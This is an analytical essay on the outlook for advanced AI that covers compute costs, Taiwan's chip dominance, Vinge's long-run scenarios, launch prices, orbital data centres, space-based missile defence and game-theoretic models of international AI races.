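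These findings also complicate Ord's claim that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every result by a constant factor, without changing how steeply that compute rises from one improvement to the next. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, it made that rise less steep, and another such advance could do the same. Ord thinks much better methods may exist, since people learn to reason without reading an entire internet of text.

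According to press reports, OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Developers increasingly use more compute after training instead, by letting models work longer on each question. This works, but the cost recurs with every use. In Ord's example, gaining two GPT generations' worth of ability this way raises the cost a hundredfold for each generation, so work expected to cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts and produced about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on a single visual puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old child can solve in a few minutes.

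Even a system that costs $10,000 an hour can become affordable as prices fall. If costs fell tenfold a year, it would cost $1 an hour after four years. Ord worries that prices will eventually stop falling, perhaps while the most capable systems are still too expensive for most tasks. So far, diminishing returns have made progress expensive without visibly slowing it, and METR found that progress was speeding up at Anthropic. Diminishing returns would matter much more if the supply of chips stopped growing before AI could do most of the research.

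### War, disaster and the supply of chips

A catastrophe could cut off that supply. In one of his 2005 scenarios, "The Machines Stop", Vinge treated semiconductors as a single point of failure for civilisation. He doubted that bad software could bring everything down while the world ran many different systems. But nearly all of those systems relied on similar chips, and an electromagnetic pulse, such as one from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, could damage them over a wide area. He thought people tended to ignore disastrous risks they couldn't quantify when taking them brought growing rewards.

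Today the more familiar worry is where the chips come from. TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). The German broadcaster DW gives the same share for the most advanced AI chips. The figure depends on what counts as advanced. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) cites older estimates that give Taiwan 68 percent of capacity under a broad definition and 80 percent for production that uses extreme ultraviolet light. The higher figure is more relevant here because leading AI developers depend on the newest chips.

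Factories outside Taiwan do not yet remove this dependence. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the delicate final stage of assembly (The Straits Times, *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*). TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona (The Straits Times, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles*, 2026), and President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*). That looks unrealistic, because projects under way would give the country only about 10 percent of world output in 2030 (Jacobs, *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*). The Stimson Center thinks matching Taiwan's advantages would probably take decades.

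An earthquake could interrupt production, since Taiwan lies on a seismic fault line, but TSMC recovered quickly from a powerful one in April 2024. A long stoppage seems more likely to come from a conflict with China, which claims the island. In November 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress on China warned that the next 24 months could shape relations across the Taiwan Strait for years. The commission reasoned that by 2028 China's leader, Xi Jinping, may have a stronger military but less confidence in other kinds of pressure, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026). Jiji Press' *中国、対日圧力を多角化* reports that China might restrict shipping or impose a blockade if it concluded that political pressure would not bring unification. American intelligence agencies do not believe that China currently plans to invade in 2027, but a blockade could stop exports without an invasion.

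The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an estimate that a war over Taiwan would reduce world output by $10 trillion, or a tenth, in one year. Existing AI chips outside the war zone would keep working, but companies could add few new ones, so progress would depend mostly on better algorithms. The delay might last until companies had rebuilt the chip industry, unless AI running on existing chips could already speed up research.

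### Three long futures without a singularity

In his 2007 talk, Vinge asked what might follow over tens of thousands of years if no singularity happened, though he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He was ranking it above other futures that people might survive, but not necessarily above catastrophe. The Long Now Foundation's summary leaves out "non-catastrophic", which makes him sound more confident than he was.

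Vinge called the first future "A Return to MADness". Environmental stress, which a singularity might have relieved, pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and they use their weapons in one "bad afternoon". The survivors return to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads could have gone off within days, perhaps without a deliberate political decision. He was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter, but he worried that military planners kept raising the level of damage they considered acceptable. Ord told 80,000 Hours that nuclear war had become a more realistic possibility since 2019.

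In "The Golden Age", education, information and hope make people behave more wisely than their leaders. Population falls peacefully to about three billion, everyone enjoys a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to work through the ideas they missed while technology was changing too fast. Vinge wanted research into extending healthy life, to encourage this future, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. He thought humans would probably still become something greater eventually, so a golden age might only postpone a transformation, though by far longer than any current forecast allows.

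Vinge considered "The Wheel of Time" the most probable of the three. In this scenario, a natural disaster or human technology sooner or later brings civilisation down, people recover, and the cycle repeats. The heroes are archaeologists and scavengers who find lost tools and software. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such collapses would be or how long recovery would take, except that the worst could kill everyone. A singularity could still happen if the survivors rebuilt an industry that could make advanced chips. He saw self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth as humanity's best hope of long-term survival, because humanity has only one civilisation to learn from and could lose it in a single disaster.

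## Launch costs, space settlement and computing in orbit

Vinge's hope for settlements beyond Earth depended on lower launch costs. In 2007, putting one kilogram of payload into low Earth orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted that price to fall at least tenfold. He meant this as a condition for long-term survival if no singularity happens, not as a condition for the singularity itself.

In a note for anyone who found the talk out of context, Vinge explained that he was not offering space settlement as an alternative to the singularity or a way to evade it. Settlement would probably matter after a singularity too, though in ways nobody can now imagine. In *The Stars Are Not Too Far* (2011), he wrote that a singularity would make interstellar travel very easy, because AIs could probably fit into starships the size of a drinks can. He did not suggest in either text that cheap rockets would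 help anyone build superhuman AI.

### Vinge's case for cheaper launches

Some satellites, such as communications satellites, earn enough to justify launch prices of $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram. Vinge thought that sending people into space at that price was a sham. Missions could carry very little, and their equipment had to be far more compact and reliable than usual, which made it enormously expensive too. He knew of several propulsion methods that could make the inner solar system about as accessible as distant ports were to eighteenth-century sailors, but they work only once a spacecraft has left Earth. He therefore urged people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut launch prices to a tenth of that level. The Lifeboat Foundation took up his argument in *Dr. Vinge* and called for investment in new launch methods, such as magnetic tracks.

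Vinge listed four ways to bring the price down:

- Prizes for demonstrating new technology, like the X Prize for private spaceflight.
- Guaranteed purchases, in which governments or large companies promise a certain number of tonnes of business a year to anyone who reaches a given price per kilogram.
- Basic research at NASA that would help others build launchers, in the spirit of the aeronautics agency that preceded it.
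- A military arms race.

He feared that the arms race was the most likely of the four and might be part of a return to nuclear confrontation. In 2011 he still thought it would probably succeed, because short, deadly deadlines can produce extraordinary results, but he called the prospect ghastly.

By then Vinge had also become more opposed to governments paying for launch development up front. Nobody had yet shown how to launch cheaply, so funding one method in advance would suppress the others, probably including the one that would have worked. Prizes and guaranteed purchases leave the financial risk with the developers. The previous forty years had been disappointing, since he estimated that the price of launch in 2011, after inflation, was about the same as in 1969.

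### What happened to the price

The cost of launch soon began to fall. Most of the figures below come from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of computing in orbit. The last figure comes from Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). All the rockets named belong to SpaceX, Elon Musk's company.

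| Launcher | Price per kilogram to low Earth orbit |
|---|---|
| Typical in 2007, according to Vinge | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Falcon 1, which first reached orbit in 2008 | at least $30,000 |
| Falcon 9 with a reusable first stage | $3,600 |
| Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018 | about $1,800 |
| Present price in 2026, according to Forethought | about $1,500 |

Vinge asked for a launch price of $500 to $1,000 per kilogram. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 60 percent since 2007, which makes his target about $800 to $1,600 today. Forethought's figure falls just inside that range, but the Falcon 9, which handles most launches, still costs more than twice as much per kilogram. Launch prices therefore meet his condition only by a generous measure. There are still no self-sufficient settlements.

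*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) says SpaceX lowered the launch price by reusing the first stage of its rockets and launching far more often. Private investors, including Musk, paid for much of the development. NASA agreed in 2006 to pay the company for each development milestone it reached. In December 2008, before the Falcon 9 had flown, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. That order closely resembled Vinge's guaranteed purchases, though NASA was buying deliveries and did not set a target price per kilogram.

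Prizes did much less. The hotel owner Robert Bigelow offered $50 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people into orbit, but the offer expired in 2010 without a winner. The American military bought some early SpaceX launches and later became an important customer, but it was not racing a rival to make launches cheap, so Vinge's fear was wrong on this point. His advice about government money was half right. NASA paid before anyone had a working rocket, but it divided the money among competing companies and paid them only as they produced results, so it never relied on a single method.

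SpaceX now creates much of the demand for its own rockets, most of which carry satellites for its Starlink internet service. Its launch business took in only about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026).

The Google team found that SpaceX's price per kilogram had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. If that continues, the price will fall from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram after about ten more doublings, or 370,000 tonnes. That would take roughly 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket, or 180 a year until 2035.

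The price already seems to be falling more slowly than this. SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes by the time Falcon Heavy appeared, and it launched more than 2,200 tonnes in 2025. Under the 20 percent rule, the 2025 launches alone should have brought the price below $1,000. SpaceX's costs may have fallen further than its prices, since it has little competition and may have profit margins of up to 75 percent, the highest estimate that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite.

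### Launch cost as an input to compute

Launch costs had little to do with AI until companies began planning to put data centres in orbit, mainly for the sunlight. A satellite that follows the boundary between day and night is almost never in shadow, so it needs no batteries for the night, and its solar panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground.

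Another motive is to escape opposition on Earth. Forethought cites an estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American data-centre projects by mid-2025. A new site can also wait five years for a connection to the power grid. A satellite operator needs approval from a few federal agencies instead of a different set of local authorities for every site. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that one of Musk's arguments for orbit is that it has no neighbouring landowners who might complain.

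The part of the cost that depends on rockets is simple to calculate:

launch cost per kilowatt = kilograms per kilowatt × price per kilogram

One of SpaceX's current Starlink satellites weighs 575 kilograms and generates an estimated 28 kilowatts, or about one kilowatt for every 20.5 kilograms. Launching each kilowatt of capacity costs about $74,000 at $3,600 a kilogram and would cost about $4,100 at $200 a kilogram. If the satellite lasts five years, that is roughly $14,800 or $820 a year. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, so at $200 a kilogram, launching a power supply would cost about as much as buying electricity on the ground. This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself.

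SpaceX plans data-centre satellites that weigh less per kilowatt. Its web page *Starmind* gives 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, which would reduce the two yearly figures to around $10,300 and $570.

Forethought adds up the other costs for one gigawatt of computing, about as much as a very large data centre on the ground:

| Data centre | Launch price per kilogram | Cost over five years |
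|---|---|---|
| On the ground, with grid power | none | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar and gas power | none | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, conservative case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. The computers cost $25.6 billion whether they are in orbit or on the ground, so even the optimistic case saves only about a fifth compared with grid power. A company that spent the whole saving on more compute would get about 1.24 times as much. With λ = 0.6 in Jones's equation, research would go about 14 percent faster. Orbit would matter more to an intelligence explosion if power, land or permits on Earth ran short, because companies could then add compute there that they couldn't build on the ground at any reasonable price.

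All of this depends on Starship, which has two stages, a booster and an upper stage called the Ship. Forethought estimates a launch cost of about $475 a kilogram if SpaceX throws both away after one flight, and $228 if it reuses the booster ten times but not the Ship. The estimate falls to $93 if both stages fly ten times and $51 if both fly 25 times. Reuse can't lower the cost below the $10 to $13 a kilogram spent on fuel and ground operations. These are SpaceX's costs, and customers might pay a good deal more.

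When Forethought published its analysis in May, SpaceX had never recovered a Ship intact for reuse. It has since caught one with mechanical arms at its Texas launch site, though the booster from that flight exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX next has to show that the heat shield can survive repeated returns from orbit without expensive repairs.

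The consultancy BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as computing on the ground, and it doubts that orbit will become competitive even if the technology improves at a realistic rate.

### SpaceX's million satellites

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million Starmind satellites. SpaceX wants to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027. People have launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957.

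Each Starmind satellite would supply an average of 120 kilowatts to its computers, so a million would supply 120 gigawatts. If the 70 kilowatts per ton refers to the peak of 150 kilowatts, each satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes. Launching all of them would take about 14,000 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would need almost 2,900 flights a year just to replace them. As of May, the Federal Aviation Administration had approved up to 145 Starship flights a year. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take about a century.

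Musk has predicted that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. SpaceX was more cautious in its prospectus, warning that computing in orbit "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expects orbital computing to fail.

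In the prospectus, SpaceX also reserved the right to launch its own payloads ahead of further government contracts and other customers' cargo in order to reach its orbital computing goals, according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*. Since no competitor is close to matching Starship, SpaceX could control both the cheapest route to orbit and much of the computing there. SpaceX also develops AI, and Forethought worries about that concentration of power.

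### The engineering objections

Communication between satellites is probably the most serious technical obstacle. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of racks of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites flying in formation, each with the computing power of one rack. The comparison uses "bisection bandwidth", the amount of data that one half of a network can send to the other half at once:

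- On the ground: ½·N·W·B
- Satellites in a flat grid: N^(1/2)·B
- Satellites in a cube: N^(2/3)·B

N is the number of racks or satellites, W is the number of links each rack has, and B is the capacity of one link. With N = 8,000, the flat grid has the capacity of about 89 links, the cube 400, and the ground network 4,000 times W. Each link in orbit is also likely to be slower. Commercial lasers between satellites carry at most about 100 gigabits a second, a hundredth of what the Google team thinks it needs. The team expects to reach the rate it needs by flying satellites only a few hundred metres apart, and it has sent 800 gigabits a second across a laboratory bench.

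Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to be competitive, but that inference, running a model after its training, may be feasible. Forethought broadly agrees. Automated researchers would run on inference, so orbital data centres could add to the research workforce during an intelligence explosion. But large experiments often involve training, which would have to stay on the ground. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, putting millions more of them in orbit would do little to speed up progress.

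Nobody can replace chips that fail in orbit. In a large data centre on the ground, about 9 percent of the chips fail each year, and technicians replace them. At the same failure rate, only about 62 percent (0.91^5) of the chips in orbit would still work after five years. Forethought allows for this by adding 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The actual failure rate in orbit could be higher or lower.

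Radiation seems manageable in low orbits. The Google team fired protons at one of its AI chips, and the memory first showed irregularities at almost three times the dose the team expects over five years. But SpaceX's licence covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Between 800 and 1,000 kilometres, Forethought expects chips to begin degrading within one or two years, even with shielding. SpaceX may therefore have to crowd most of its satellites into the lower part of that range.

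Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Critics often call cooling impossible for this reason, but by Forethought's figures, a panel at 40°C gets rid of 866 watts per square metre. A satellite using 120 kilowatts would therefore need about 140 square metres of panel, roughly half a tennis court. Forethought estimates that this would make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. However, nobody has yet flown such light radiators at this scale, and older designs would be much heavier.

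Other objections concern the satellites' effects on other people and the atmosphere. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the government to refuse the licence. The objections filed included the risk of collisions and the danger of falling debris to people on the ground. SpaceX promised to check each satellite in a lower orbit before raising it. At the end of their lives, the satellites would burn up and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which burning up 10,000 tonnes of satellites a year changed temperatures there by 1.5 degrees. Replacing a million Starmind satellites every five years would mean burning up about 430,000 tonnes a year.

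Forethought thinks orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of computing capacity before 2030, but could hold much of the capacity added in the 2030s. By then, the supply of chips may limit growth more than the supply of rockets. Moving data centres to orbit would not ease a chip shortage or reduce dependence on Taiwan for chips.

### Interceptors in orbit

Vinge saw some merit in the objection that a real space programme would be too dangerous in the short term. He warned that having cheap access to space is very close to having a weapon of mass destruction. He accepted this risk, which he hoped was small, because space settlements would make humanity much safer in the long run.

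He doesn't explain the comparison in his slides, but a rocket that can reach orbit can also deliver a warhead almost anywhere on Earth. An object dropped from orbit without a warhead is less of a threat. At orbital velocity, each kilogram carries as much energy as about seven kilograms of TNT, so a 150-tonne Starship payload carries about 1.1 kilotons. That is less than a tenth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and the payload would lose much of it in the atmosphere. A country that already has nuclear missiles would gain little from dropping things out of orbit, but it might gain more from putting defences there.

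Golden Dome, an American missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include satellites that destroy enemy missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for American lawmakers, used current launch prices to re-estimate the cost of older designs for such interceptors. Those designs could stop only one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. Cheaper launches cut their estimated cost over twenty years by 35 to 40 percent, from $264 billion to $161 billion for the cheapest design and from $831 billion to $542 billion for the most expensive.

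Further falls in launch costs would save much less, because interceptors now account for most of the cost, according to analysts cited in Albon's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). A more ambitious defence also needs many more interceptors. In 2026 the CBO priced a hypothetical system that would meet the goals in Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The space-based part would cost $720 billion, have 7,800 satellites and could stop ten intercontinental missiles launched at once, according to *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026), by the Russian news agency Prime.

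Suppose each satellite weighed a tonne and lasted five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for twenty years would mean launching about 31,000 tonnes. At $1,500 a kilogram, that would cost $47 billion, or 6.5 percent of the $720 billion, so the system would still be expensive even if launches were free.

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion in total, but it keeps the design largely secret, and the CBO did not try to estimate the cost of the Pentagon's version, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. The Pentagon has allocated $3.2 billion for prototypes of the space-based interceptors, but the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has said he won't deploy the interceptors unless they prove affordable and possible to build in large numbers, according to UNN's *"Trump's Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet on Technologies*. The Democrats, who take control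 of Congress in January, also question the cost and the need, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump*. Ronald Reagan's similar plan in the 1980s ended because of its cost, technical problems and weak political support.

A defence that stops ten missiles could worry a rival that relies on a second strike, even though it could not protect the United States from a full Russian attack. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles and an American surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. Fifteen are left to retaliate, and if the interceptors stop ten, only five get through. Any other threat to the surviving missiles would make the defence more valuable to an attacker. The rival might plan to fire at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous, or to destroy the satellites at the start of a crisis.

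The rival could also build more missiles, as McNamara predicted in 1967. An interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world and has only a few minutes to reach a missile that is still climbing, so the CBO's system needs 780 satellites for every missile it can stop. If the rival added ten missiles and fired them all from one area, the United States would need roughly another 7,800 satellites. Even if these cost only half as much as the first set, the United States would spend $36 billion for each extra missile, far more than any missile costs to build.

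## Why rivals might race despite a shared danger

A country that builds more missiles makes its rival less safe, but it seldom endangers itself by building them. Advanced AI may be different. If a country lost control of a superintelligent system, its own people could die along with everyone else. Every country would then seem to have good reason to hold back, yet many people expect countries to race anyway. Their argument has five premises:

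1. Better AI gives whoever has it an advantage over rivals.
2. During an intelligence explosion, a short lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate or disarm all rivals.
3. Building AI safely takes extra time.
4. The winner keeps most of the prize, but everyone suffers if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe.
5. No country can rely on the others to hold back.

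If all five are true, every country may race even though all would prefer that none did. Several researchers have modeled this argument using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers make different assumptions about whether a rival might hold back.

### The claim that somebody will build it

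In 1993 Vinge argued that if a singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, he wrote, progress would continue because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic". A government that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He also thought competitors would favour superhuman machines without built-in safety rules, despite the greater danger, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable.

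This is an argument that somebody will build superhuman AI. It doesn't require armies, or even hostility, since companies competing for customers would be enough. The claim that a military arms race is the likeliest route to a singularity is a separate one, and Vinge did not make it. (He did fear that an arms race was the likeliest route to cheap rockets.)

Vinge came closest in 2005, when he distinguished two speeds at which a singularity might arrive. A soft takeoff would last years, while a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He imagined a hard takeoff as the side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing coup that perhaps nobody intended, or the chaotic climax of a military arms race, but didn't say which was most likely. He considered a hard takeoff plausible and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one, so an arms race appears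 in his account as one of the bad ways for a singularity to begin.

In arguing against bans, he assumes that someone else can always carry on. That was a natural assumption when researchers expected to need only a good enough computer and the right program. The leading developers now need enormous data centres filled with chips made mostly by one Taiwanese company, so few countries or companies could keep working at the frontier despite a ban. More will be able to as better algorithms reduce the compute required. For now, whether anyone holds back depends on what a handful of governments and companies expect from one another.

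### How a lead of months could become decisive

Shulman and Armstrong worried about how fast the leader in AI could develop new weapons during an intelligence explosion. They did not expect AI weapons such as drones to upset the balance between the major powers, because a country with slightly older weapons, including nuclear ones, can still deter an attack.

A constant lead in time becomes much more valuable if progress accelerates, as the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 illustrates. Suppose two countries have the same number of chips and follow the same curve, but one starts six months later. When the leader has been on the curve for a year, it gets 1.8 times as much research labour from its chips as its rival does. After four and a half years it gets 32 times as much, although the rival is still only six months behind. If growth were exponential at the initial rate, the ratio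 would stay at 1.65.

Shulman and Armstrong use nuclear history to argue that such delays are realistic. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up with the United States even though its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain needed seven even though it had taken part in the project. If AI sped up progress enough, a leader with a head start of that length could secure a monopoly, with far less money spent and far fewer lives lost than if the United States had tried to keep its nuclear monopoly.

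There are good reasons to doubt that a short lead in AI would be decisive. A thief can copy an AI system much faster than anyone can build a uranium plant, and a rival with enough chips could run the copy almost at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Research labour is also not the same as military power, since somebody still has to manufacture whatever the AI designs. Nobody knows whether a six-month lead would be decisive, but a government that expects the winner to take everything may race even if it is mistaken.

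### Trading safety for speed

The premise that safety takes time is easier to defend. Shulman and Armstrong point out that extra computing power lets AI systems think faster or run as more copies. Either would speed up research and leave people unable to supervise it in detail. Countries that were optimistic or careless about the danger would therefore tend to take the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and winning the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is not safe, the result is a disaster.

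A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. These two effects balance when

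safety level = m/(e·n)

Here n is the number of teams and m is the range over which their capabilities vary. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. A large m means skill matters much more than risk-taking. When m is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

With m = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
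|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so do more teams in every case shown here. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only the weakest teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

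The race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. If teams know their own capabilities and are not very hostile to each other, revealing every team's capabilities can make the race safer, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing.

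The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure e or m for real countries. The model also leaves out the most important choice here, whether to race at all. Every team has to compete, so the model describes only how carefully rivals would race. It assumes that a disaster can't be worse for a team than its bitterest enemy's success, which is strange if the disaster kills everyone.

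### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing whether to race. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risks. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receive a payoff of W, while the other receives a smaller payoff, L. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both also face an expected harm c from loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

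A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious raises its chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x. It therefore gains

g = (1/2 − x)(W − L)

and loses c. Suppose that W = 10, L = 2 and x = 1/4, so that g = 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Own choice | Rival cautious, c = 1 | Rival accelerates, c = 1 | Rival cautious, c = 4 | Rival accelerates, c = 4 |
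|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

When c = 1, accelerating is better for each country whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

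When c = 4, a country facing a cautious rival does better to be cautious too, so mutual caution is a Nash equilibrium. In general, restraint is stable if the expected harm c exceeds g. In this example c only has to exceed 2, even though being first is worth 8 more than being second, because accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by only 25 percentage points.

Mutual acceleration is also a Nash equilibrium when c = 4, and it remains one however large c becomes, so the danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A country whose rival accelerates faces the danger whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of being first.

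How confident does a country need to be that its rival will be cautious? If it puts that probability at q, caution gives it an average of q·c − g more than acceleration, so caution is better when

q > g/c

With g = 2, a country needs to be more than 50 percent confident if c = 4, but only 20 percent if c = 10 and 2 percent if c = 100. A government that took extinction seriously would need some trust in its rival, but not much.

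Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary AI, and these earnings count for more if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each country can punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating from then on. Suppose that g = 2 and c = 1, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and that a country earns 1 per round if both are cautious, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. The threat of permanent punishment is then enough to keep both cautious as long as AGI has less than about a 55 percent chance of arriving in each round. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because the punishment may come too late. Shulman and Armstrong had the same worry about treaties, because a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become strong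 enough to ignore later sanctions.

The result depends on rivals earning more in the meantime if they are all cautious than if they all accelerate. That could be true if rushed products caused accidents or public backlash, but not if faster development brought in more revenue.

In the RAND game, somebody always builds AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, considers the case in which both sides might build nothing. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes and the payoff is zero. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, and everyone loses D if it doesn't. Mutual restraint is stable if the probability of losing control is greater than

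W/(W + D)

The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing AI down. Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, so a country that waits while its rival succeeds would have nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 percent. But the inability to retaliate is a reason to race only if the rival is racing, so the probability of doom at which mutual restraint becomes stable doesn't depend on how bad losing would be.

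The post also quotes a better objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks any agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because each side could easily break out and would fear that the other was about to. This is a claim about q, the chance that the rival really is waiting. A government can use the formulas to find the value that q must exceed, but not to estimate q itself.

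A commenter also suggested that the people who decide may not judge outcomes by their country's interests. An ageing leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might accept even a substantial risk of doom to win the race.

### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), David Tan argues that once a race is under way, the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy AGI.

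In his model, two rivals are each able to deploy. The prize is worth V and deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability p, which rises as researchers spend more time on safety. If it is not safe, both sides lose D, no matter who deployed it. Suppose that second place is worth nothing. The side that deploys first can expect

p·V − (1 − p)·D − I

Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys with the same probability of safety. A side that waits can therefore expect

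−(1 − p)·D

The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions and cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better than waiting whenever p·V exceeds I, or

V > I/p

But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize also covers the risk of catastrophe:

V > (I + (1 − p)·D)/p

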